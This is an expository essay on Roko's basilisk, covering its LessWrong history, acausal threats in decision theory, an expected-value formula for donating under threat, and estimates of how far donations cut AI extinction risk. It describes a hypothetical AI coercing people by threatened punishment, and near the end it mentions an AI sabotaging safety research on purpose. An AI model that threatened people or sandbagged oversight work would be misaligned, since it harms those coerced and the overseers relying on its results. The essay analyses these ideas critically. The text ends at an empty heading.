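# Is it worth helping to build a friendly AI that might punish those who do not help?

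## Where the question came from

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people for having done too little to create it. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality, decision-making and AI. He suggested that an otherwise benevolent superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might harm people who had known how much depended on its creation but still withheld money. For anyone who has heard the argument, the practical question is whether giving money or work to such a project is worthwhile, given both the small expected gain to humanity and the possible punishment for refusing. People sometimes add the claim that compliance would leave everyone better off.

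### Friendly AI and the duty to give

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, started LessWrong in 2009. He had earlier founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a donor-funded group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People around the institute expected that an AI would one day improve its own design until it far surpassed human intelligence, a transition they called the singularity. Such a system might destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. They called this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

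Their answer was friendly AI, a superintelligent AI whose goals preserve what humans value. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a wiki with little sympathy for LessWrong, explains that an AI that is friendly in this sense need not obey anyone or make people happier. "Unfriendly" covers every system that nobody has shown to be friendly, including one that is indifferent to people.

In 2004, Yudkowsky had proposed a goal for such an AI called coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and would act on that instead of on values written down by its programmers. This leaves room for people's moral views to improve. Yudkowsky soon called the proposal obsolete, but in 2010 people on LessWrong still discussed it as the plan.

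Donors had reason to think that the work depended on them. LessWrong users commonly held that governments and universities had neglected existential risk out of shortsightedness, a view that the contributor Jonah S. described and largely shared in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010). Donors also did not have to be sure that a gift would work. In August 2010 Paul Crowley, commenting on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that it was enough to expect a non-negligible reduction in risk. He meant "expect" in the sense of probability theory, where one multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If the outcome is the survival of humanity, the product can be large even when the probability is very small. Jonah S. agreed with the principle, but replied that one has to take special care to check that an organisation does any good at all.

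Some people at the institute estimated how many lives donations would save. RationalWiki cites a talk that put the figure at about 800 for every $100. Anna Salamon, one of the institute's researchers, said in 2014 that her estimate had fallen but was still high, and that she would not call any particular calculation robust. But in the spring of 2010, some supporters were acting on such beliefs. A programmer who posted as PeerInfinity described keeping an ordinary job and donating as much as possible to the institute. When PeerInfinity asked about splitting the donations with another group, the institute answered that donating only to it would still do the most to reduce existential risk.

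It is hard to say how widely people felt this duty. Someone who had spent a summer at the institute could not recall anyone there asking for a donation, and thought fanaticism was more common among well-wishers online than among people who had worked with the staff. A former roommate of Roko's wrote that they had often argued that radical self-sacrifice does not occur in humans and makes a poor ideal.

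### The two posts

On 22 July 2010 Roko published *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, about how giving to charity burdens the giver. He wrote that markets bring self-interest roughly into line with the general good by paying people to do what others value, but that charity has no such mechanism. Someone who gives away most of their income takes resources from a few people close to them (friends, a partner, children) and spreads a tiny benefit over billions. Those few people resist, and the billions don't notice the benefit. This is the reverse of a problem in public choice theory, the economic study of politics, where a lobby wins a large favour for a few people at a small loss to everybody, and most people don't bother to resist.

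The resistance Roko had in mind was social. He argued that friends find the donor weird and that potential partners keep away, partly for the sake of their own future children. The donor also loses status, in his view, because they have less to spend on visible luxuries and because the most effective causes are odd. Roko reported strained relations with his own family, and mentioned an important figure in the field whose partner had pressed for less involvement. He also cited psychological studies of status and courtship, though he said each was only a small amount of evidence.

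Commenters were not persuaded that altruism was to blame. One pointed out that people close to us resent anything that takes our time and attention, including an expensive hobby, and that donors can look for friends who approve of giving. Roko replied that his conclusion still stood, because the amount of giving that is best for the donor differs from the amount that is best for the world. He thought that the best amount for the world was almost everything a Westerner had, and he knew of nobody who had given 99.5% of their disposable income to any charity. In a later edit, he granted that someone who gave about 5% to a conventional charity could do well personally while doing some good. The post still described a conflict between the donor's interests and the world's, which gave each donor a reason to leave the giving to others.

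The next day, in a post called *Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*, Roko offered a way to close the gap. The post included the threat that made him known. It argued that a friendly AI would wish its makers had hurried, because about 150,000 people die every day and the AI could have saved some of them. Donors in 2010 would have given more if they had expected to suffer for holding back. The AI might therefore have precommitted to punish those who held back, which means binding itself in advance to do it. Once the AI existed, it would have no reason to punish them, because doing so could not make it arrive any sooner.

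Only people who knew about existential risk were expected to give "100% of their disposable incomes". People who had never thought about it would enjoy the good future that the AI brought about. Roko guessed that this future might be a hell for "a significant fraction" of the people then working or donating to reduce existential risk, perhaps the less generous half. Giving more out of fear might not protect them, because an AI would gain most by threatening people who would respond to the threat. Roko conceded that this would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian", meaning that an agent that cares only about total welfare might accept it. He added that one person at the institute had already worried about the idea so much that they had nightmares.

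Many of the donors would be dead before any such AI existed. According to RationalWiki's account of the post, the AI would simulate them to predict what they would do, and then punish the simulations for it. A donor has reason to fear this only if a faithful copy of a person counts as that person. Yudkowsky had defended this view of identity on LessWrong, but many people reject it.

Roko proposed to avoid the punishment by buying a lottery ticket. He relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, so anyone who buys a ticket wins in some branch. If the buyer has firmly resolved to give all the winnings to AI research, the version who wins makes an enormous donation, and Roko thought that this would meet the AI's demand for the price of the ticket. The buyer could go on living normally in nearly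 all the other branches. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure". Lotteries pay out less than they take in, so giving the same money directly would on average fund more research. The plan helps only if the AI would accept a sincere resolution in place of the money.

### The deletion and two common errors

Yudkowsky replied with an angry comment, then deleted the post and its discussion. The anthropologist Beth Singler dates the comment to 24 July in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*. He banned the topic from LessWrong, and the ban lasted until October 2015. Yudkowsky later explained that he had never believed Roko's scenario, but had feared that some variant of it might work and saw no benefit to readers in learning of it. The ban drew far more attention to the idea than the post had. The name "Roko's basilisk" came into use in 2011, after a commenter compared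 the idea to an image in a David Langford story that harms anyone who looks at it.

The deletion also removed the comments in which LessWrong users had argued against Roko. For several years, RationalWiki was the main source on the affair. Two errors became common in retellings.

Roko was writing about the friendly AI that the institute hoped to build and that would run on CEV, though the punisher is sometimes mistaken for a hostile machine. His argument depends on the AI being benevolent. A hostile AI would have no humanitarian reason to wish that it had arrived earlier, whereas a benevolent one could accept the suffering of some donors in order to save many more people. That benevolence also invites the obvious reply, which Yudkowsky made, that an AI with humane values would not torture anyone for failing to help.

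Roko meant the post as an objection to building an AI on CEV. The other error is to read it as an appeal for donations. When a commenter remarked that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob to the institute than to raise money for it, Roko agreed and sided with the mob. He wanted the institute to replace CEV with, in words that RationalWiki preserves, "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The two readings are easy to confuse because both assume that if people build this AI, it will punish those who gave too little. Roko concluded from this that nobody should build it, but later writers attributed to him the conclusion that everybody should donate.

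The post did contain some advice for individuals, since it presented the lottery ticket as a way to satisfy the AI. A person who accepts the premise but has no power over what others build still has to decide whether to donate. So it is fair to ask about donations, even though Roko did not use the post to raise money.

### Choosing against a copy of oneself

Causal decision theory, the most widely held view among decision theorists, tells an agent to choose by what its act will cause. A later punishment cannot cause a donation in 2010, so an AI that followed this theory would not punish people for choices it could no longer affect. Roko drew on a different family of theories, which people on LessWrong were developing at the time. The standard way to explain them is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, without consulting the other, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs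 are as follows.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $10 each | $0 for you, $15 for the other |
| **You defect** | $15 for you, $0 for the other | $1 each |

Suppose your opponent is an exact copy of you, in the same situation and with the same thoughts. Under causal decision theory, you treat the copy's move as fixed, because your own move can't change it. If the copy cooperates, you get $15 by defecting and $10 by cooperating. If the copy defects, you get $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting pays more in both cases, so you defect. The copy reasons the same way, and you each get $1.

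Logical decision theories also take into account how copies of an agent, or other agents' predictions of it, mirror its choice. Two exact copies will make the same move, so the two outcomes in the table where their moves differ cannot happen. The remaining outcomes are $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, so you cooperate. Both moves result from the same reasoning, so you decide both when you decide what that reasoning recommends, even though your move does not cause the copy's.

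Yudkowsky's version is timeless decision theory, which cooperates in the dilemma when both players use it and both know that they do. It was still unfinished in 2010, and his long paper on the subject put off the formal statement of the algorithm. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, then developed updateless decision theory, which picks the best overall policy (a rule saying what to do in each situation) instead of the best single act. Functional decision theory is a later, related theory. The opponent may not have to be an exact copy. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, reports that some decision theorists recommend cooperating with any opponent who is similar enough, an idea Douglas Hofstadter calls superrationality.

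### Threats that nobody sends

If two players' choices can be linked without contact, the players may live at different times. *Acausal Trade*, an introductory article, describes bargains between agents that cannot interact, one of which may live in the other's future. The agents need not resemble each other or want the same things. Neither can be certain that the other exists, so each has to estimate how likely the other is to exist and what it would do.

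Roko saw that the same link might let a future program threaten someone living now. Suppose Alice lives now and Bob is a computer program that will run after her death or in her old age. Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. Alice has read the program and is certain it will run one day, so she has a reason to pay, although Bob has never spoken to her and does not yet exist. If Bob followed causal decision theory, Alice would see from his program that he would not waste effort on punishing a choice already made, and she could keep her money. But if he follows a logical decision theory, he can take into account that Alice has in effect been running a copy of him in her head, so his decision and her prediction of it are linked.

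This is an acausal threat, which is never sent and works only because the victim and the threatener predict each other. If Alice, the victim, cannot foresee what Bob will do, his policy of punishing her gives her no reason to comply. Bob also has to foresee how Alice will respond to tell whether that policy would gain him anything.

In the game against a copy, both copies gain when their choices are linked, but in an acausal threat, Alice would be better off if Bob could not influence her. A theory that recommends cooperating with a copy need not recommend giving in to a threat, and nobody has formally shown that any logical decision theory gives in to blackmail.

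A donor deciding whether to fund friendly AI also knows much less than Alice, who has Bob's program in front of her and knows that it will run. The donor doesn't have the AI's program and can't be sure that the AI will exist. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone on Earth knew enough about such an AI for it to blackmail them. The donor can at most assign a probability to the punishment and consider it alongside the cost of the gift and the good it might do.

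## The costs and benefits written as one sum

To compare the cost of a gift, the good it might do and the threatened punishment, a donor has to put all three in the same unit. Money works if each amount is what a person would pay to gain or avoid something. The donor then subtracts the expected value of refusing from the expected value of contributing, and contributes if the result is above zero.

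### Deriving the formula

Take someone who refuses. There is some chance, p, that the future goes well without their help, and V is what humanity gains if it does. Few people value a dollar for strangers as highly as a dollar for themselves, so V needs a weight, w. Someone who counts everybody equally has a w of 1, and someone who cares only about themselves has a w of 0. There is also a chance, qR, that a future AI punishes this person, who would then suffer a loss of L. Refusing is therefore worth

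w·p·V − qR·L

Contributing costs c. It raises the chance of a good future from p to p + Δp, and it changes the chance of punishment from qR to qC. Contributing is worth

w·(p + Δp)·V − qC·L − c

Subtracting the first line from the second removes w·p·V, which appears in both, and leaves the net value of contributing:

w·Δp·V + (qR − qC)·L − c

The initial probability of the good future has dropped out of the sum, because a donor gets credit only for changing it. Likewise, the risk of punishment counts in favour of giving only by the amount a gift lowers it, qR − qC, so a high qR alone is not a reason to give. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth and I Must Scream", a supercomputer called AM kills everyone except five people, whom it torments without end. If an AI like AM were on its way, qR would be high, but a donation would not protect the donor, because AM does not care who paid for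 it and qC would be just as high.

The difference also matters for people who worry that knowing about the AI has already put them at risk. According to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, some commenters complained that reading Roko's post had made the AI more likely to punish them. If they were right, they could not undo the extra risk by unreading the post, and it would give them a reason to donate only if donating would remove it.

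In Roko's post, donors' only reward was escaping punishment, though others have supposed that the AI would also reward them in other ways. Such a reward would add another term of the same form to the sum, the increase in the chance of receiving it multiplied by its value. A reader of *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post written after the ban ended, joked that anyone who accepted Roko's terms had made a bad deal and should have demanded a vast reward for a halfhearted effort.

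### An illustrative example

The figures below are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of them, and they serve only to show how the terms compare.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of the contribution | $10,000 |
| Δp | Rise in the chance of a good outcome | 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion |
| V | Gain to humanity from a good outcome | $8 × 10¹⁵, or $1 million for each of 8 billion people |
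| L | Loss to a person whom the AI punishes | $10⁹, or $1 billion |

Setting L at $1 billion means that a person would pay about $1,000 to get rid of a one-in-a-million chance of the punishment, even though hardly anyone could pay $1 billion to escape it outright. This value makes the punishment a thousand times as bad as missing one's own $1 million share of the good outcome.

Multiplying Δp by V gives an expected gain to others of $800,000, which is 80 times the cost. So anyone with a w above 1/80 should contribute even if nobody has threatened them. This threshold is modest, since a person at it would give up a dollar only if strangers gained more than $80.

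People below that level see the matter differently. In a LessWrong thread from December 2010, *Best career models for doing research?*, a commenter who had spent five years on these questions complained that those who try to do anything "bear all the costs, internalize only tiny fractions of the value created", and almost certainly have no effect anyway. The donor in the example is in this position, paying the full $10,000 for a 1 in 10 billion chance of deciding the outcome and an expected personal benefit of a hundredth of a cent (10⁻¹⁰ of $1 million). The gift can still be worth making, but only to someone who puts some value on the benefit to the other 8 billion people.

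If w is 0, only the threat can justify the expense. The protection must be worth more than $10,000, so qR − qC must exceed 10,000 divided by a billion, or 1 in 100,000. The requirement changes as follows between complete selfishness and complete impartiality.

| w | Worth of the others' gain to the donor | Net value with no threat | Value of qR − qC at which the donor breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
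| 0 | $0 | −$10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1/160 | $5,000 | −$5,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1/80 | $10,000 | $0 | 0 |
| 1 | $800,000 | $790,000 | −79 in 100,000 |

The negative figure in the last row means that an impartial donor would still give even if the gift raised their own risk of punishment by less than 79 in 100,000. With these numbers, a threat of punishment that people could avoid by donating changes the decision only for those who care very little about strangers.

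The answer depends on the numbers used. If Δp were a hundred times smaller, the expected gain to others would be $8,000, and even an impartial person would keep the money unless the threat of punishment made up the difference. Real estimates of Δp and V vary by far more than a factor of a hundred, and some people in the 2010 thread measured V in galaxies.

### Roko's figure of 1 in 500

A few months after Yudkowsky deleted his post, Roko returned to LessWrong and wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. He said they had given him the means to do himself harm through a moment's carelessness, and that this harm was enormous even when multiplied by a small probability. In a bracketed remark that *Roko's basilisk* quotes, he added that the chance was not all that low, and put it at around 1 in 500.

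If qR − qC were 1/500 and L were $1 billion, the threat term would be worth $2 million. That is 200 times the cost of the gift and 2.5 times its benefit to others, even with w at 1. The threat term alone would justify the gift, so even a completely selfish person ought to pay. The same would be true for any L above $5 million.

There is little reason to accept the figure of 1 in 500. Roko did not derive it or say which event it applied to, and he was warning other people away from the subject, not estimating the return on a donation. The closest match in the formula is qR, the risk to someone who knows the argument and does not comply. The protection is worth $2 million only if donating eliminates that risk. If a donation lowered the risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 501, the protection would be worth about $4,000, and a selfish person would do better to keep the $10,000.

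The 1/500 figure also looks high because four conditions must all hold. An AI with the power to punish has to exist, it has to be willing to punish, it has to be able to reconstruct a person who may have died long before, and the reconstruction has to count as that person. The probabilities multiply to 1/500 only if each condition, given the ones before it, has on average a little over a one in five chance. Yudkowsky put the chance that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping it at about zero.

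### When only total giving counts

So far the example has assumed that giving $10,000 is enough to count as a contributor. Under the much stricter condition in Roko's post, a donor had to give all of their disposable income.

Suppose the donor has a disposable income of $40,000 and gives $10,000. By this standard they are still a refuser, so their qC equals their qR and the threat term is zero. The net value of the gift is w·Δp·V − c, the same as if nobody had ever thought of the basilisk. A selfish donor has lost $10,000 and is no safer. The same would be true of a gift of $39,999, because only giving the full $40,000 provides any protection.

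That protection costs the full $40,000, so for someone with a w of 0 the break-even difference rises from 1 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. Even this is too low, because it counts every dollar equally, and the last few thousand dollars pay for things that are much harder to do without than the first few thousand. Roko had just written at length about what extreme giving does to a donor's friendships and family. Someone who believes that giving everything would remove a 1 in 500 risk of punishment still has a reason to do it, but the threat alone gives nobody a reason to give only a quarter.

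If the AI punished only the less generous half of donors, as Roko also guessed, a donor's safety would depend on how much everyone else gave. A donor just below the middle could escape punishment by giving slightly more than the donor just above it. But if the threat frightened all of them into doubling their donations, their ranking would stay the same and the same half would remain in danger.

An AI could avoid the threshold by scaling the punishment to how little each person helped. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post that takes the threat more seriously than most, describes an AI that torments people to the extent that they failed to make its existence more likely. This AI is no longer based on coherent extrapolated volition. Its goal depends on its own existence, and it need not be friendly. If the loss shrinks in proportion to the share of income given, the donor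 who gives $10,000 out of $40,000 removes a quarter of it.

Let q be the chance of punishment. If each dollar given reduces the punishment equally, it saves q·L/40,000 in expected loss. With L at a billion dollars, that saving exceeds a dollar only if q is above 40,000 divided by a billion, or 4 in 100,000, the same threshold as under the all-or-nothing rule. Every dollar saves the same amount, so if the first is worth giving, the rest are too. Stopping partway makes sense only for someone who finds each further dollar harder to give up, as most people would.

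If Roko was right that giving out of fear makes a person a better target, qC could be larger than qR, and the threat term would count against giving. In the example, an increase in risk of only 1 in 100,000 would add an expected loss as large as the gift.

### Raising the chance that the punisher exists

A donation to the AI that issues the threat has another effect, which the formula hides inside qC. That AI can punish people only if somebody builds it, and the donor has just helped. Write e for the chance that the punishing AI comes to exist if the donor refuses, and δ for the amount by which the gift raises that chance. If the AI exists, let r be the chance that it punishes a given refuser and k the chance that it punishes a given contributor. Then

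qR = e·r

qC = (e + δ)·k

qR − qC = e·(r − k) − δ·k

The term e·(r − k) is the protection that the donor gains by changing sides, and δ·k is the danger they add for themselves by making the AI more likely. If the AI is certain to spare a contributor, k is 0 and so is the added danger. But under the all-or-nothing rule, a partial donor's k equals r, so they get no protection and still add to their own danger. Such a gift therefore leaves the donor worse off than qC = qR would suggest.

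The expected loss is tiny for any one person. If the AI that would save humanity is also the one that would punish refusers, δ can be as large as Δp, or 10⁻¹⁰, and multiplying that by a loss of $1 billion gives ten cents. But every refuser bears an expected loss of up to ten cents, and none of them agreed to it. A donor who cares about others should subtract w times ten cents for each refuser. For a thousand refusers this is $100·w, against a benefit of $800,000·w, so the total is negligible only if there are few enough refusers. A donor who cares about nobody else subtracts nothing, and the threat can most easily influence such donors.

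The threat is hard to keep without this effect. In *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, the AI adopts its policy because compliance would increase the number of possible worlds in which it exists. If donations didn't make it more likely to exist, it would have no motive to punish anyone who withheld them. Roko's original version depends slightly less on this effect, since his AI also wanted to exist sooner. If a donation only hastened an AI that was certain to be built, δ would be zero, and V would then have to mean the value of the time saved.

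Donors can avoid the effect by choosing what they fund. Someone who believes that a certain AI would torture people who did not pay for it can pay, or can try to stop anyone from building it, as Roko wanted. Stopping it lowers e, which reduces the risk to both contributors and refusers. Yudkowsky said that if he expected an AI design to behave this way, he "would just build a different AI instead". A gift to a different AI can have the same Δp, with a δ of zero or less. The change in the donor's own risk from one gift would again be worth no more than about ten cents, so the gift is not worth making for purely selfish reasons either. But anyone with a w above zero has a reason to prefer funding the AI that would punish nobody.

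### Which terms people dispute

Most arguments about the basilisk are about one part of this sum. People who ask what a donation to AI safety achieves are arguing about Δp and V, and for anyone who gives strangers much weight, the answer may be enough to decide whether to donate without considering the threat. Yudkowsky replies that an AI with humane values would not torture people, and puts qR so close to zero that a donation has nothing to reduce. Others accept that some AI might punish refusers but argue that another might just as well punish contributors. That raises qC, so qR − qC could be zero or negative. Some object to multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous L at all.

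If giving in invites the threat, qR should not be treated as a fixed number, because an AI's reason to punish may depend on whether people like the donor would pay. Testing the claim that compliance would leave everyone better off requires more than one donor's sum. It means adding c for all contributors to the expected losses of all refusers, and comparing the total with what humanity gains.

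## What one person's effort gains for humanity

If nobody threatens the donor, the sum reduces to w·Δp·V − c. The donor then needs to know how much a good future is worth (V) and how much one gift raises its chance (Δp). Published estimates of how much a dollar lowers the risk of extinction differ by a factor of about two million, and people also disagree about whether some gifts raise the risk.

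### The size of the future

The best-known argument that V is enormous comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated how many potential lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it has 10¹³ stars and that the computers around each star could together perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the computers could simulate 10³⁸ people at once. If each person lives for about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Counting only biological humans, with 10 billion around each star, he still estimated a loss of more than 10 trillion lives a second.

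Bostrom recommended putting safety ahead of speed, although these figures seem to favour the fastest possible technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of settlement by years or decades at most. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he reckoned that lowering existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, arriving a year sooner is worthwhile only if it adds less than about one in a billion to the risk. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" in his title to mean the value lost through delay, but later writers mostly use it to mean the value lost through extinction, according to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*.

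Later versions of the argument use larger numbers. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a Slate Star Codex blog post defending this kind of reasoning, quotes a critic on Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10⁵⁴ years of life. Bostrom gave that estimate a 1% chance of being right and concluded that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. At a hundred years per life, his inputs actually give about 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times as many. The error doesn't change his conclusion, because with a V this large almost any Δp above zero is enough.

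The critic complained that such arguments give "a false sense of statistical precision by slapping probability values on beliefs". That is mainly a complaint about Δp, and many people distrust any argument that depends on a tiny probability. Some objections to V, however, apply even when the probabilities are of ordinary size.

The philosopher David Thorstad made one in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Saving humanity from one danger is worth less if another is likely to finish it off soon afterwards. Let r be the chance of extinction in each century and v the value of a century of human life. If r never changes, getting through the present century is worth

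v + (1 − r)·v + (1 − r)²·v + … = v/r

If r is 20%, v/r is five centuries. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth a hundredth of that, or five years, compared with Bostrom's figure of more than 10 million years. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only r·v/r = v, or one century. This result is awkward for people who think humanity is in great danger, because a higher r makes each percentage point of risk reduction worth less.

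The usual reply is that r will fall. If humanity has a one in ten chance of reaching a state in which extinction is practically impossible, Bostrom's 10 million years shrink only to a million. Thorstad doubts there is good evidence that r will fall so far and stay low. People who want to build a friendly AI have a particular reason to expect this, because they think the AI would also protect humanity from other dangers. On their view, V is astronomical only if the AI would provide that protection.

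Others saw little need to consider the distant future. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, told Yudkowsky that he was interested in global catastrophic risks, a broader class than existential risks, and did not think it important to distinguish the two very sharply. A donor who agrees can leave out the distant future and count only the people alive today, as Anna Salamon did in her estimate for the Singularity Institute.

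### Where eight lives per dollar came from

Salamon presented the estimate at the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit. The LessWrong post *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* records her four probabilities.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds an advanced AI before humanity dies of something else | 80% | 80% |
| Without safeguards, the AI kills everyone | 80% | 64% |
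| People manage to make safeguards | 40% | 25.6% |
| Current work is what saves us | 30% | 7.7% |

Salamon put the risk of the world ending at 64% without safeguards, and the chance that current work prevents this at about 7%. Multiplying that 7% by 7 billion people gives about 490 million lives saved in expectation. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) wrongly guessed that the 7% was the chance of the world ending.

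She then divided the lives by the effort. A commenter on a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011) transcribed her words: "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives". She gave the same number for half a day of a person's time. At those rates, 490 million lives correspond to a total effort of about $61 million, or about 1,200 years of full-time work. The two totals match if a year's work costs $50,000.

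This division gives the average effect of the whole effort, but a donor needs to know what the next $100 would add. The two are equal only if every dollar does as much good as the one before. A commenter on the LessWrong post similarly said that their own decision depended on the difference their actions could make "on the margin".

One can test the estimate against the institute's running costs. In an interview recorded by GiveWell (2011), the institute listed four salaries of between $36,000 and $80,000 and a fellowship programme at about $15,000 a month, which add up to roughly $400,000 a year. At eight lives per dollar, that money would have saved 3.2 million lives a year in expectation, equivalent to lowering the risk of human extinction by about 1 in 2,200 every year. In its 2011 appeal, the institute reported that since the beginning of 2010 it had held its annual conference and helped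 the philosopher David Chalmers with a paper. Its plans for the coming year included three chapters in an academic volume and a list of open research problems. Work of this kind may have lowered the risk by that much, since the field was tiny and the institute hoped to attract others to it, but none of these items measures a change in the risk.

LessWrong users harshly criticized the calculation's inputs. One called a statement such as "Probability that AI will kill us = 80%" devoid of content, and another compared it to a number made up in the shower. Salamon had told her audience not to trust the calculation too much. She had also called the bargain robust, but later retracted that claim.

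However, correcting for ordinary overconfidence would still leave the estimate very high. If each of the four probabilities is twice as high as it should be, their product is 16 times too high, and a dollar still saves half a life. To reject the conclusion, one has to think that the combined error is a factor of many thousands. Four probabilities that were each ten times too high would be enough, and so would a single input that was wrong by that much. The largest errors are probably in the 30% for current work and the $61 million that supposedly buys it. People in 2009 did not know what kind of AI anyone would build, so they had little basis for judging whether their research would apply to it.

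### Two other estimates

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, another LessWrong post, directly estimates how much an extra dollar reduces the risk from AI. It assumes that one AI researcher, picked at random, will determine the fate of humanity, and that money can persuade researchers to take safety seriously. The author multiplies a 10% risk from AI by the 30% of researchers who are careless but open to persuasion, then divides by $10 million, which is a hundred times the $100,000 cost of a graduate student's year. The result is a fall in risk of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per dollar. The post equates this to a little over two lives saved per dollar, but for 7 billion people the figure is 21. The author found even the smaller number suspiciously large, and noted that researchers work in groups rather than alone.

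The third estimate is much lower. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* counts only the years of life that people alive today would lose. It puts the total risk from all existential threats at 1% over the century and assumes that spending $1 billion a year throughout the century would lower it to 0.99%. Under these assumptions, each $1 billion saves about 330,000 years of life, or one year for $3,000. Varying the inputs gives a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life, with a mean of $9,200.

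The last column of the table below shows, for each estimate, how much a donor must care about strangers for the $10,000 gift in the earlier example to be worth making. In that example, a good outcome is worth $1 million to each of 8 billion people.

| Estimate | Fall in extinction risk per dollar | Lives saved per $1 million, out of 7 billion | w at which $10,000 breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salamon's talk | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 million | 1 in 9 million |
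| *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 21 million | 1 in 24 million |
| *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 9 | 1 in 10 |

Salamon's figure differs from the lowest one mostly because she assumed progress would cost $61 million, while the lowest figure is based on a cost of $100 billion. She also thought the danger was much greater. None of the three authors had data on how spending affects the risk.

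Even the lowest estimate makes the gift worthwhile for someone who values a stranger's dollar at more than ten cents of their own. But the $10,000 could also go to another cause. At nine lives per million dollars, saving a life costs about $110,000, while charities that distribute mosquito nets can save one for several thousand. A donor who accepts that estimate and counts only people alive today would save more lives by funding nets. Friendly AI becomes the better choice if the risk is much higher than 1%, if money reduces the risk more than the estimate assumes, or if future generations count.

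### What a whole society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones considers what a country should spend. He starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. The usual American figure is about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year (about $86,000). If the danger falls within the next ten or twenty years, removing it would be worth 5% to 10% of national income every year.

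In practice, spending would remove only part of the danger, and Jones has to assume how much. He tries a wide range of assumptions and finds that in many cases it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if he gives no weight to future generations. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

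Thorstad's objection does not apply to Jones's result, which does not depend on galaxies. The result still depends on a guess about how well the spending works, and it applies to a country, whose members all benefit from what each of them pays. An individual who values their own life at $10 million and believes Salamon's estimate gains only about one cent's worth of personal safety for each dollar they give. Giving is worthwhile for them only if they also care about other people's safety, or if an arrangement makes everyone pay.

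### When AI systems do part of the research

The older estimates assumed that people would do all the safety research. AI systems now do some of it, which could make one person's contribution smaller or larger.

If AI systems do nine times as much research as all human researchers combined, and do it equally well, then a person who joins the field contributes a tenth of the share they would have without AI. But if people must check each result before anyone can rely on it, and checking is the slowest step, then an extra person who can check results speeds up all of the research, including the AI systems' work.

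Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how far researchers can trust an AI's work on controlling AIs. An AI with goals its makers did not intend might do that work badly on purpose, and subtle flaws in a safety method are hard to find. While this worry remains, Δp is likely to fall for someone who runs routine experiments and to hold up better for someone who can tell whether a convincing result is sound. Donors can now pay for computing time as well as salaries, which makes small gifts easier to use, but computing time is of little use if nobody is available to check the results.

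### Gifts that could do harm

A person's effort can also increase the risk, making Δp negative. In August 2010, Ian Turner asked on the GiveWell blog what would happen if a charity trying to reduce existential risk "ended up bringing about the end of life". As Crowley said, it is enough for a donation to reduce the risk in expectation, but the donor still has to work out whether it does.

*Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* estimates a 20% chance that AI will be conceptually clean, so that researchers can prove how a system will behave, and a 60% chance that it will be messy, so that they have to learn by experiment. Applying Salamon's 7% to the clean case gives 1.4%. For the messy case, the author guessed somewhat lower probabilities and got 1.8%. The author also thought that the institute, which was working on clean AI, discouraged work on messy AI. If AI turned out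 to be messy, that could leave the field to people who did not care about safety, and a donation to the institute might lead to deaths.

A commenter replied that most academics already worked on messy AI, so an extra researcher would add more by working on clean AI. Another thought the two approaches conflicted only over funding. AI systems of the 2020s learn from data, and their makers cannot prove how the systems will behave, so they are much closer to the author's messy case. The institute's supporters may have been right to worry about AI and still have funded research suited to a different kind of machine.

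Some research makes AI both safer and more powerful. Training a system to follow instructions makes it easier to control, but also easier to sell, and the income pays for the next system. A donor who funds such work makes AI somewhat safer but also speeds up its development, and has to decide whether faster development is good.

### The cost of a day's delay

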